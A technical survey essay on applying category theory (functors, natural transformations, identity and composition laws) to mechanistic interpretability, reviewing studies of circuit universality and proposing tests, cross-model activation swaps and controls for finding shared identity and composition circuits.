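The representations that networks learn for groups are functors. Each functor maps the group's single object to a vector space and the identity element to the identity matrix, and it preserves composition, since ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b).

Suppose two networks both represent a dial with five positions. Network A places the positions around a circle in order, so turning the dial one step rotates A's vectors by 72°. Network B uses frequency 2, so the same step rotates its vectors by 144°. The two representations are functors from the same category.

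A natural transformation between them is a conversion τ from A's vectors to B's that works for every turn. One can picture it as a square. A's vector for the current position is at the top left, and A's vector after the turn is at the top right. B's vectors for the same two positions are underneath. Turning the dial moves from left to right, and τ moves from top to bottom. The square commutes if turning and then converting gives the same vector as converting and then turning:

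τ∘A(turn) = B(turn)∘τ

If τ is also reversible, it is a natural isomorphism, and the two functors count as equivalent.

Whether A and B are equivalent depends on which conversions one allows. Doubling every angle converts A into B, because 2(θ + 72°) = 2θ + 144°. No linear conversion can do this, because it would have to preserve sums of vectors. In A, the vectors for positions 1 and 4 add up to about 0.62 times the vector for position 0, but in B they add up to about −1.62 times it. Category theory makes the choice of conversions explicit, but it doesn't determine which ones to allow.

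### Circuits as arrows with adjustable weights

O'Neill describes transformer circuits as parametric morphisms, "morphism" being another word for arrow. An ordinary arrow from X to Y is one fixed function. A parametric morphism is a space P of possible weights together with a function

f: P ⊗ X → Y

that takes weights and an input and returns an output. The symbol ⊗ means that f is linear in the weights and in the input separately. To compose two of these, one feeds the output of the first into the second and keeps both sets of weights. In this language, the part of a head that chooses where to attend is one parametric morphism, and the part that determines what it carries is another. Paths through the network are composites, including the path from a previous-token head to an induction head.

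O'Neill's account mostly restates the one by Elhage and colleagues, and attention scores don't fit its definition because they aren't linear. A score compares two input vectors, so doubling every input quadruples the score instead of doubling it. The account also leaves out softmax, so it doesn't cover key composition in the induction circuit. The paper has no experiments. In it, "universal" means that every similar construction factors through the given one in exactly one way, not that the construction recurs across networks.

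Categorical deep learning applies related ideas to the design of networks. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the field needs a single theory for both the constraints a network should satisfy and the operations that implement it. A simple constraint is that a layer should treat the two pixels of a tiny image alike:

f(swap(x)) = swap(f(x))

If swapping a linear layer's two inputs must swap its two outputs, its weight matrix must have the rows (a, b) and (b, a), so only two of its four weights are free. A similar condition for lists requires the result for a whole list to depend only on its first item and the result for the rest. This leads to recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step.

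Such laws hold for every network of a given design, trained or not. They limit the layer to two free weights, but training sets the values of those weights. A recurrent network has to reuse its weights at each step, but this doesn't make those weights multiply group elements. Categorical deep learning is therefore a theory of architectures. It can explain the identity maps and composition that all networks of one design share from the start, but not which circuits they learn.

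### Equivalent features in two networks

Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, use category theory to compare trained networks. They treat an architecture as a category whose objects are the shapes of the activations at each layer and whose arrows are types of operation, such as convolution. Training supplies the weights, which amounts to choosing a functor. Two networks of the same design, a and b, have functionally equivalent features if there is a natural isomorphism between their functors. For activations z in network b, this means

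τ_next(layer_b(z)) = layer_a(τ(z))

In other words, one can convert b's activations at any layer, run them through a's next layer, and get the converted form of b's next activations. This is a strict version of patching between networks, because it must work at every layer.

The paper argues that networks have equivalent features if they satisfy linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss stays nearly constant along a straight line between their weights. Researchers have found such lines between separately trained networks after reordering the units. If the argument worked, it would be strong support for universality, but the proof has a gap. It first assumes that the activations also mix linearly along the line, which does not follow from a constant loss. It then derives

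(W_a − W_b)(z_a − z_b) = 0

and concludes that W_a and W_b have the same effect on z_b. In the first layer, both networks receive the same input, so the second factor is zero whatever the weights are. With weights of 2 and 3 and an input of 1, the equation holds, but the outputs are 2 and 3.

The experiments look for equivalent features within a single network. An algorithm repeatedly merges the two units in a layer whose incoming and outgoing weights are most alike. In VGG16, an image classifier trained on the small CIFAR-10 dataset, merging removed 77% of the weights and lowered accuracy only from 93.51% to 91.78%. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, it removed only about 5% of the weights in VGG networks and 10% in another design, ResNet50. Some merged units may have been inactive, since two units with weights near zero also look alike. Chen and colleagues show that a network can contain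 many interchangeable parts, but not that a second network learns the same ones.

### Wiring, computation and explanation

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) separate how a network's parts are connected from what they compute. The syntax is a diagram of boxes and wires, and the semantics is the function each box computes. A functor connects the two, so the boxes' functions and connections determine the function of the whole diagram.

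In this framework, the two routes from Taq-i Kisra to Baghdad are different diagrams with the same overall function. One has a box from landmarks to countries, wired to a box from countries to capitals, and the other has a single box from landmarks to capitals.

An explanation is another structure-preserving map, from the diagram to terms that people understand. Gauderis and colleagues require it to agree with what the parts compute. For example, someone who examines only the function of a box labeled "finds the country" should arrive at the same label. The explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct each box's function to within a chosen error, which rules out empty labels such as "a mathematical function".

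Many explanations could meet these conditions, so they prefer the most concise. They define a description length in bits:

length = (wiring) + (functions of the boxes) + (interpreting those functions)

They prove that an explanation never needs more bits than this. They also derive a parsimony criterion, which says that splitting a network into simpler parts gives a better description only if the bits saved in the first two terms at least offset any increase in the third. The criterion follows almost directly from the definition of length, and the third term is hard to measure because it depends on what the reader already understands.

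The worked example is a small linear classifier that identifies an animal and its color from 64 inputs. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16. As a single block of 256 weights, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A version in which both outputs use a shared intermediate step takes 1,824. Removing the connection from that step to the color output, which doesn't need it, reduces the total to 1,744.

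Multiplying the two matrices on the animal path together would shorten the description to 1,136 bits by the same count, but it would leave out a step that the network takes. The strict version of the framework doesn't allow this, because every original part must have a counterpart in the new diagram. The paper also discusses looser versions, which only require the overall function to stay the same. Under those, a preference for short descriptions could make a two-step circuit look like a direct association.

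Gauderis and colleagues did not test the framework on a trained network. Their results also concern one network at a time, so finding a short description of one network doesn't imply that it fits another.

### Can a language for every network predict anything?

These frameworks can describe every network of a given kind, whether its weights are random or trained, so they do not predict that any particular circuit will recur.

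There is also a mathematical version of this problem. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that when researchers match a network to a simpler algorithm, the match is a natural transformation:

τ∘(operation in the network) = (operation in the algorithm)∘τ

Here τ converts the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and the operations include interventions such as patching. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a match always exists if τ can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, with a flexible enough τ, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification, a task they could not do.

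A commuting square is therefore weak evidence unless researchers limit τ. But allowing only linear conversions could miss real matches, because networks may store some information nonlinearly. The two dial networks, for example, would fail a linear test even though doubling the angles converts one into the other. The complexity of τ may still be informative when its existence is not, since Sutter and colleagues also found that the τ needed for a perfect match became simpler as language models trained.

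Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter match, in which the equation must hold for each component of the algorithm as well as for its overall behavior. For chained facts, the network would need one part that matches "find the country" and another that matches "find the capital". This is closer to what strong universality requires, but it still depends on sensible limits on τ.

### Laws that can fail

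Category theory is more useful once researchers specify the objects, arrows and permitted conversions, because the laws can then fail. Sun and Toneva similarly define exactly when two interpretations are equivalent. Several studies from 2026 test whether neural networks preserve a particular structure.

*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) examines whether changes to an image correspond to operations on a vision network's activations. Rotating an object's hue by 30° and then by 40° is the same as rotating it by 70°, so the operations on the activations should combine in the same way. A rotation of 0° should leave the activations unchanged. Sun proves that such operations exist only if images that produce the same activations still do so after the change. For example, if a network's activations encode an object's width but not its height, no operation on them can reproduce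 a change that swaps the two.

In Sun's experiments, chains of hue rotations worked about equally well regardless of length, while the score for chains of blurring operations fell steadily from 0.760 to 0.481 as the chains grew longer. Testing the composition law thus revealed a difference between the two operations, but it did not isolate an effect of training. On a measure of how regular the hue structure is, an untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868. Much of the structure came from the images and the architecture, so a test of the laws needs an untrained network as a baseline.

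The naturality square can also be used to measure similarity. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) compares brain scans from five people with the activations of three image classifiers. One can apply a change, such as replacing an object with an animal, either to the brain activity before converting it into classifier activations or to the classifier activations after the conversion. The score is 0 if both orders give the same result and 1 if the results agree no better than they do for shuffled data. The change between inanimate and animate things scored best, at 0.39, and the next best type of change scored 0.52.

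In a synthetic test, one model kept only an object's position, while another kept only its size, orientation and color. Both models scored about 0.99 on a standard similarity measure. Kamitani's score was about 0.02 for the properties a model kept and 0.57 for those it lost. But a random model also scored about 0.57, so a baseline of 1 may be too lenient, and a score of 0.39 may be less impressive than it looks. Kamitani calls the use of category theory an analogy, because nothing forces the fitted maps to preserve identity or composition.

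Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, look for a functor inside the network. They trained small transformers on two sets of entities with the same pattern of relations, then asked for the counterpart of an entity whose pairing had been held out of training. The models learned to find it by adding roughly the same vector to each entity's representation. The models learned to chain two relations before they learned to find counterparts, and very strong weight decay prevented them from finding counterparts but not from chaining relations. In Gemma 2 and Llama models, the representations of counterparts moved closer together in later layers as the right answer became more likely.

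Minegishi and colleagues call the added vector a functor, but they test only whether it maps each entity to its counterpart. A functor must also preserve the composition of relations. They acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is mostly correlational. To apply to universality, the naturality square would have to connect two networks that differ only in their random seed, and none of these studies makes that comparison.

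## How would one search for identity and composition circuits?

No published study seems to have searched for identity and composition, as category theory defines them, across model families. Minegishi and colleagues come closest, because they tested small networks on chains of two relations that the networks had not seen together. Their categories have no identity arrows, though, and the networks had to output the entity at the end of the chain, not the composite relation. The networks may also have been able to find that entity from the second relation's label alone. In the default setup, each category has 10 entities and 90 relations between them, with labels drawn at random from 10,000. About 99% of the labels occur only once in a category, so the second label nearly always determines the final entity. Chaining also improved with far fewer labels, where this shortcut is less reliable,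 so the shortcut may not be the whole explanation.

Other research uses the same vocabulary for different purposes. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) states the identity and associativity laws to describe architectures. A direct search would have to combine existing methods with several experiments that nobody seems to have run.

### Turning the laws into tests

Suppose a network has an internal code for each operation, such as a function vector that makes it perform a task. A candidate identity i must satisfy f∘i = f and i∘f = f for every operation f that can precede or follow it. To test this, a researcher would insert the code for i before or after f and compare the output probabilities with those for f alone. The difference should be no larger than that caused by rewording the prompt.

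A search for an identity circuit may find no components, because a skip connection can pass its input along unchanged. This is much like the identity in *Cutoff Theorems for the Equivalence of Parameterized Quantum Circuits (Extended)* (2025), which treats circuits as a category where the identity is a wire with no gates. The test should therefore use tasks that can't be solved by passing the input along unchanged, such as working out from context which symbol means "do nothing".

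Passing the test is also little evidence of which components a network uses. If i and j are both identities for the same object, then i = i∘j = j, so they must do the same thing, but two networks could do it with different components.

For composition, write [f] for the network's code for f, and C for the candidate circuit. The laws then require

C([g], [f]) = [g∘f]

C([f], [id]) = [f] = C([id], [f])

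C([h], C([g], [f])) = C(C([h], [g]), [f])

The last line requires the circuit's own output to work as its next input. This is stricter than checking for associative answers, which a network with a correct composition table gives automatically. A network that stores composites in a different format from simple operations fails this test even if all its answers are right.

Adding function vectors would pass the identity and associativity tests, with the zero vector as the identity. But vector addition gives the same result in either order, so the test operations must include pairs like "add 10" and "double", for which order matters.

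These requirements also distinguish composition from wiring in which f merely feeds g. With such wiring, the network computes f(x) and then g(f(x)) for a particular x, without representing g∘f itself. To tell the two apart, a researcher could take an activation from a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where Basra is and patch it into a prompt that mentions only Lyon. If the model answers "Paris", the activation carried the composite operation, whereas "Baghdad" would mean it carried a value computed from Basra.

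### A category with two objects

A small category shows what these tests can catch. It has two objects, countries and cities. One arrow, *capital*, takes each country to its capital, and another, *home*, takes each city to its country. Going from a country to its capital and back changes nothing, so home∘capital is the identity on countries. But capital∘home takes Basra to Iraq and then to Baghdad, so it is a new arrow, called *seat* here. Each object also has an identity arrow, called *stay*. That makes five arrows, and composing them never produces a sixth.

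| Second arrow | after stay (country) | after stay (city) | after capital | after home | after seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay (country) | stay (country) | – | – | home | – |
| stay (city) | – | stay (city) | capital | – | seat |
| capital | capital | – | – | seat | – |
| home | – | home | stay (country) | – | home |
| seat | – | seat | capital | – | seat |

Of the 25 pairs, 12 are undefined. *Capital* can't follow itself, for example, because it needs a country and produces a city.

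A researcher who tested only three compositions could mistake *seat* for an identity. Applying it after *capital* gives *capital*, applying it before *home* gives *home*, and applying it twice gives *seat*. Only composing it with *stay*, the real identity on cities, reveals the difference, because the result is *seat* instead of *stay*. The test prompts must include cities that aren't capitals, such as Basra, because *seat* maps Baghdad to itself. A group can't contain a false identity like this, because only its identity element equals its own square.

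One could train a network on such a category by giving it two arrows as arbitrary symbols and asking for their composite, or for "undefined" if they have none. The network could easily memorize 25 pairs, so the experiment needs a larger category, such as the functions within and between a set of two items and a set of three. This category has 48 arrows, only 8 of which have inverses. They form 2,304 ordered pairs, of which 1,416 have a composite.

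A network trained on half of these pairs would have to infer where each arrow starts and ends, reject mismatched pairs that it has not seen, and distinguish the two identities. Always answering "undefined" would be right 39% of the time, so defined and undefined pairs need separate scores. Adding questions about the result of applying an arrow to an item would also let researchers check whether the code for a composite arrow works on items. This would connect the task of multiplying group elements with the task of chaining facts. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

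### Monoids, automata and groupoids

In a group, every element has an inverse and every pair of elements composes. A general category requires neither property, and experiments can test the two differences separately. A monoid has an associative operation and an identity element, but some members may lack inverses. A groupoid is a category in which every arrow has an inverse, but some pairs of arrows may not compose.

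| | Every arrow has an inverse | Some arrows have none |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs compose | Group: many experiments | Monoid: a few experiments |
| Some pairs do not | Groupoid: apparently none | Other categories: almost none |

Inverses matter because networks trained on group operations seem to score a candidate answer c by how close abc⁻¹ is to the identity. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when c⁻¹ may not exist by training a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 165. Multiplication can lose information when the modulus is not prime. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12, so 3 has no inverse.

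Chen and colleagues sort the numbers by the largest factor that each shares with the modulus. Modulo 6, this gives the classes {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. Each class is a small group with its own identity. In {2, 4}, the identity is 4, since 4 × 2 = 8 and 4 × 4 = 16, which leave remainders of 2 and 4. Like *seat*, 4 equals its own square and leaves some things unchanged but not others. In their account, the network first determines the product's class, then scores the candidates in that class using its identity and inverses.

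Scores calculated this way explained 71% to 99% of the variance in the network's scores, depending on the class, and one attention head's pattern followed the boundaries between classes. But the calculated scores compare only candidates within the correct class, so the fit can't show how the network finds that class. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and their main results come from one seed. The results suggest that the readout found in groups can work without global inverses, but confirming this would require interventions and more seeds.

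In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) intervened on a circuit for the identity element. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of facts such as "dc = c", with symbols whose meanings changed from one sequence to the next. This example shows that d is the identity, so the answer to "dp =" must be p. One attention head raises the scores of both d and p. Another attends to earlier facts that reveal the identity and lowers the score of d, which leaves p. When the researchers shifted the activations on other questions towards those typical of identity questions, the model gave both symbols in the question nearly equal scores. When they then inserted a false fact that made one of those symbols look like the identity, that symbol's score fell.

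The circuit satisfies the identity law without composing anything, so passing the identity test doesn't imply that a network has a composition circuit. In this model at least, the head that suppresses the identity is also the main copying head. Patching it raised the probability of a copied answer by 0.91, and no other head had an effect above 0.08.

The model got about 60% of associativity questions right, compared with at least 99% of identity questions. In an associativity question, the model can work out xy from "xg = f", "gd = y" and "fd = z", because xy = x(gd) = (xg)d = fd = z. The model also did well on unfamiliar semigroups, which are associative but may have no identity element. Given the 60% figure, it probably relied more on other strategies than on associativity there. The detailed analysis covers one model, although other training runs showed similar patterns. In *Can Neural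 Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) also tested networks trained on groups for the identity element, commutativity and subgroups, and found evidence that the networks' representations can capture such properties.

Another way to study composition without inverses is to use automata, which move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. Each symbol is a function from states to states, a string of symbols is the composite of their functions, and the empty string is the identity. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) describes a theorem that every finite automaton breaks down into simple groups and resets. A reset sends every state to the same one, so it has no inverse.

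For some automata, as for some groups, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can in principle process strings of any length, but *Semidirect Fourier Delta Attention* (2026) notes that such shortcuts may fail on lengths not seen in training. Longer strings are therefore a useful held-out test. Another test would be to insert "do nothing" symbols into a string and check that the result stays the same. This is demanding because, as *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) explains, a head that sees only the latest symbol can carry out resets, but adding an identity puts the task outside the class such a head can handle, since leaving the state unchanged requires remembering what came before.

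Researchers should also check what the training objective rewards. *A Neural Network for Semigroups* (2021) trained networks to complete multiplication tables with a penalty for breaking associativity, and the penalty improved their predictions of the original tables. If such a network passed an associativity test, the penalty would be the obvious explanation.

### A search in pretrained models

One can express the category of countries and cities in words, so a search could use language models even though they were not trained on tables of arrows. It could go as follows.

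1. Choose matched tasks. These would include each arrow alone, each composite, repeating the city or country, and an unrelated task with similar prompts and answers. Models that can't do the single steps would drop out, because their failures on composites would be uninformative.
2. Locate the components for each task by patching, with several independent searches per model. Both are standard practice.
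3. Apply the identity and composition tests to the components found. This would be new.
4. Compare models that differ only in their seed, then models from different families. Researchers have done this for copying and indirect object identification, but not for circuits that had first passed tests based on the laws.
5. Swap the codes for operations between models through a learned map.
6. Keep everything fixed and repeat the tests on operations that played no part in the search, such as the currency of a country.

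Méloux and colleagues point out that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test. The laws help by requiring a candidate to do something specific enough that a test can show whether it does it.

One possible starting point is a finding, described in *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026), that Llama-3.1-8B handles several cyclic tasks with a shared mechanism for addition, located in 28 MLP units in one layer. Adding in a cycle means composing rotations, so researchers could look for a counterpart in other model families. The paper's own experiments transplant activations between separately discovered circuits that share few units, for tasks with a similar circular structure. The paper reports that a mismatch between the operations limits how well circuits can use that shared structure, which is a reason to match tasks by operation as well as by the shape of their representations.

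### Swapping activations between models

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, developed a suitable method for the swaps. It learns a rotation Q for each network, which gathers the information that matters for the task into a few coordinates. To patch an activation from a source network into a target network, one calculates

new activation = Q_target⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_target h_target + D Q_source h_source]

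where each h is an activation and D selects the coordinates to replace. In other words, one rotates both activations, copies the selected coordinates across, and rotates the result back. The swap must work in both directions, and Grant reports the accuracy of the worse one.

One-way translation was too easy a test. Grant trained networks to read a series of objects and then produce the same number of responses. Two-way swaps between recurrent networks needed about four dimensions to work well, but a one-way map worked almost perfectly with only two. A one-way map can draw on information that the source network holds but doesn't use. It also needs to find only one activation per answer that works in the target network.

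Two-way swaps can also detect when two networks solve a task differently. They worked well between recurrent networks with different seeds but poorly between a recurrent network and a transformer, although standard similarity scores suggested a closer match. The recurrent network keeps a running count, whereas the transformer recomputes the count at each step. Grant trained only a few seeds of each design, on simple tasks, and no one has yet used two-way swaps on codes for operations.

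Before a swap, one has to decide which layers correspond. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learned maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from three families. Each layer in one model corresponded to a band of neighboring layers in the other, and maps restricted to a single source layer performed worse. A search that pairs layers by relative depth could therefore miss a real match. Probes and steering vectors also transferred between models, but the maps include a nonlinear step, so the maps' success is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than success with a rotation would be.

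An accurate translation may also fail to help the model that receives it. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) used a linear map to transfer activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M while the larger model answered multi-step questions. The map explained about 88% of the variance in the target activations, but the transfer did not improve the answers. The smaller model's activations may have contained nothing useful for the task. A swap avoids this ambiguity because it tests whether the answer changes as predicted rather than whether it improves.

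Researchers have also transferred the locations of circuits instead of activations. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learned to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller model's. This worked best from a 1-billion-weight Llama 3 model to a 3-billion-weight one, and less well for Qwen 2.5 and for larger size differences. The predicted circuits did better than random ones. But the method learns which components to match by rewarding faithfulness in the larger model, so its success doesn't show that matched components do the same job.

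### Controls

A search needs cases with known answers. Sun and Toneva used compiled transformers with six known algorithms, and Bayat Makou and colleagues trained networks to follow two different rules. One proposal for composition is to compare a compiled network that builds a code for g∘f with another that applies f and then g to each item. Both would give the same answers, so a test that can't distinguish them isn't measuring composition in the sense required here.

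Random circuits with the same number of heads and MLP units per layer as the candidate show how much of an effect comes from disturbing that many components. Networks with random weights show what the architecture and the learned map can achieve without any training on the task.

This second baseline is needed because, as Sutter and colleagues showed, a flexible enough map can succeed even on untrained networks. Researchers should therefore repeat each swap with a rotation, an unrestricted linear map and nonlinear maps of increasing size, and report results on trained and untrained networks for each. They should also fit the map on some operations and test it on others, since a flexible map could otherwise memorize which activation goes with which answer.

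Allowing only linear maps isn't a complete solution. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences and stored them in a clearly nonlinear form. A linear search might miss this mechanism, even though it is a circuit for copying. The paper also reports no known example of a pretrained language model that encodes a variable with a causal role nonlinearly, so linear maps are a reasonable place to start.

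### Deciding in advance what would count

Raw success rates are hard to compare across models, so one could put them on a common scale:

score = (success between networks − success with an untrained network) / (success within one network − success with an untrained network)

If swaps succeed 87% of the time between two trained networks, 95% within one network and 15% with an untrained network, the score is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but choosing it beforehand prevents researchers from adjusting it to fit the result. With a cutoff of 0.9, the rules might be:

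| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Networks that differ only in seed pass the law tests on held-out operations. Their matched components overlap as much as in repeated searches of one network and are connected in the same way. Swaps through a rotation score at least 0.9 in both directions. | Strong universality |
| Networks pass the law tests and use the same kind of intermediate codes, as interventions confirm, but their components differ or swaps require a more flexible map. | Weak universality |
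| Some networks build a code for the composite, while others chain the steps or recall the answer directly, and no common principle predicts which. | Neither |
| The tests fail to separate the compiled networks, or untrained networks do about as well as trained ones. | No conclusion |

A failed swap alone should not count as "neither", because a linear swap would fail even between the two dial networks with different frequencies. Differences between families can't refute strong universality either.

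One should judge universality separately for identity and composition, and for each operation tested. Networks trained from different random seeds could share a circuit for the identity element and still compose elements in different ways.
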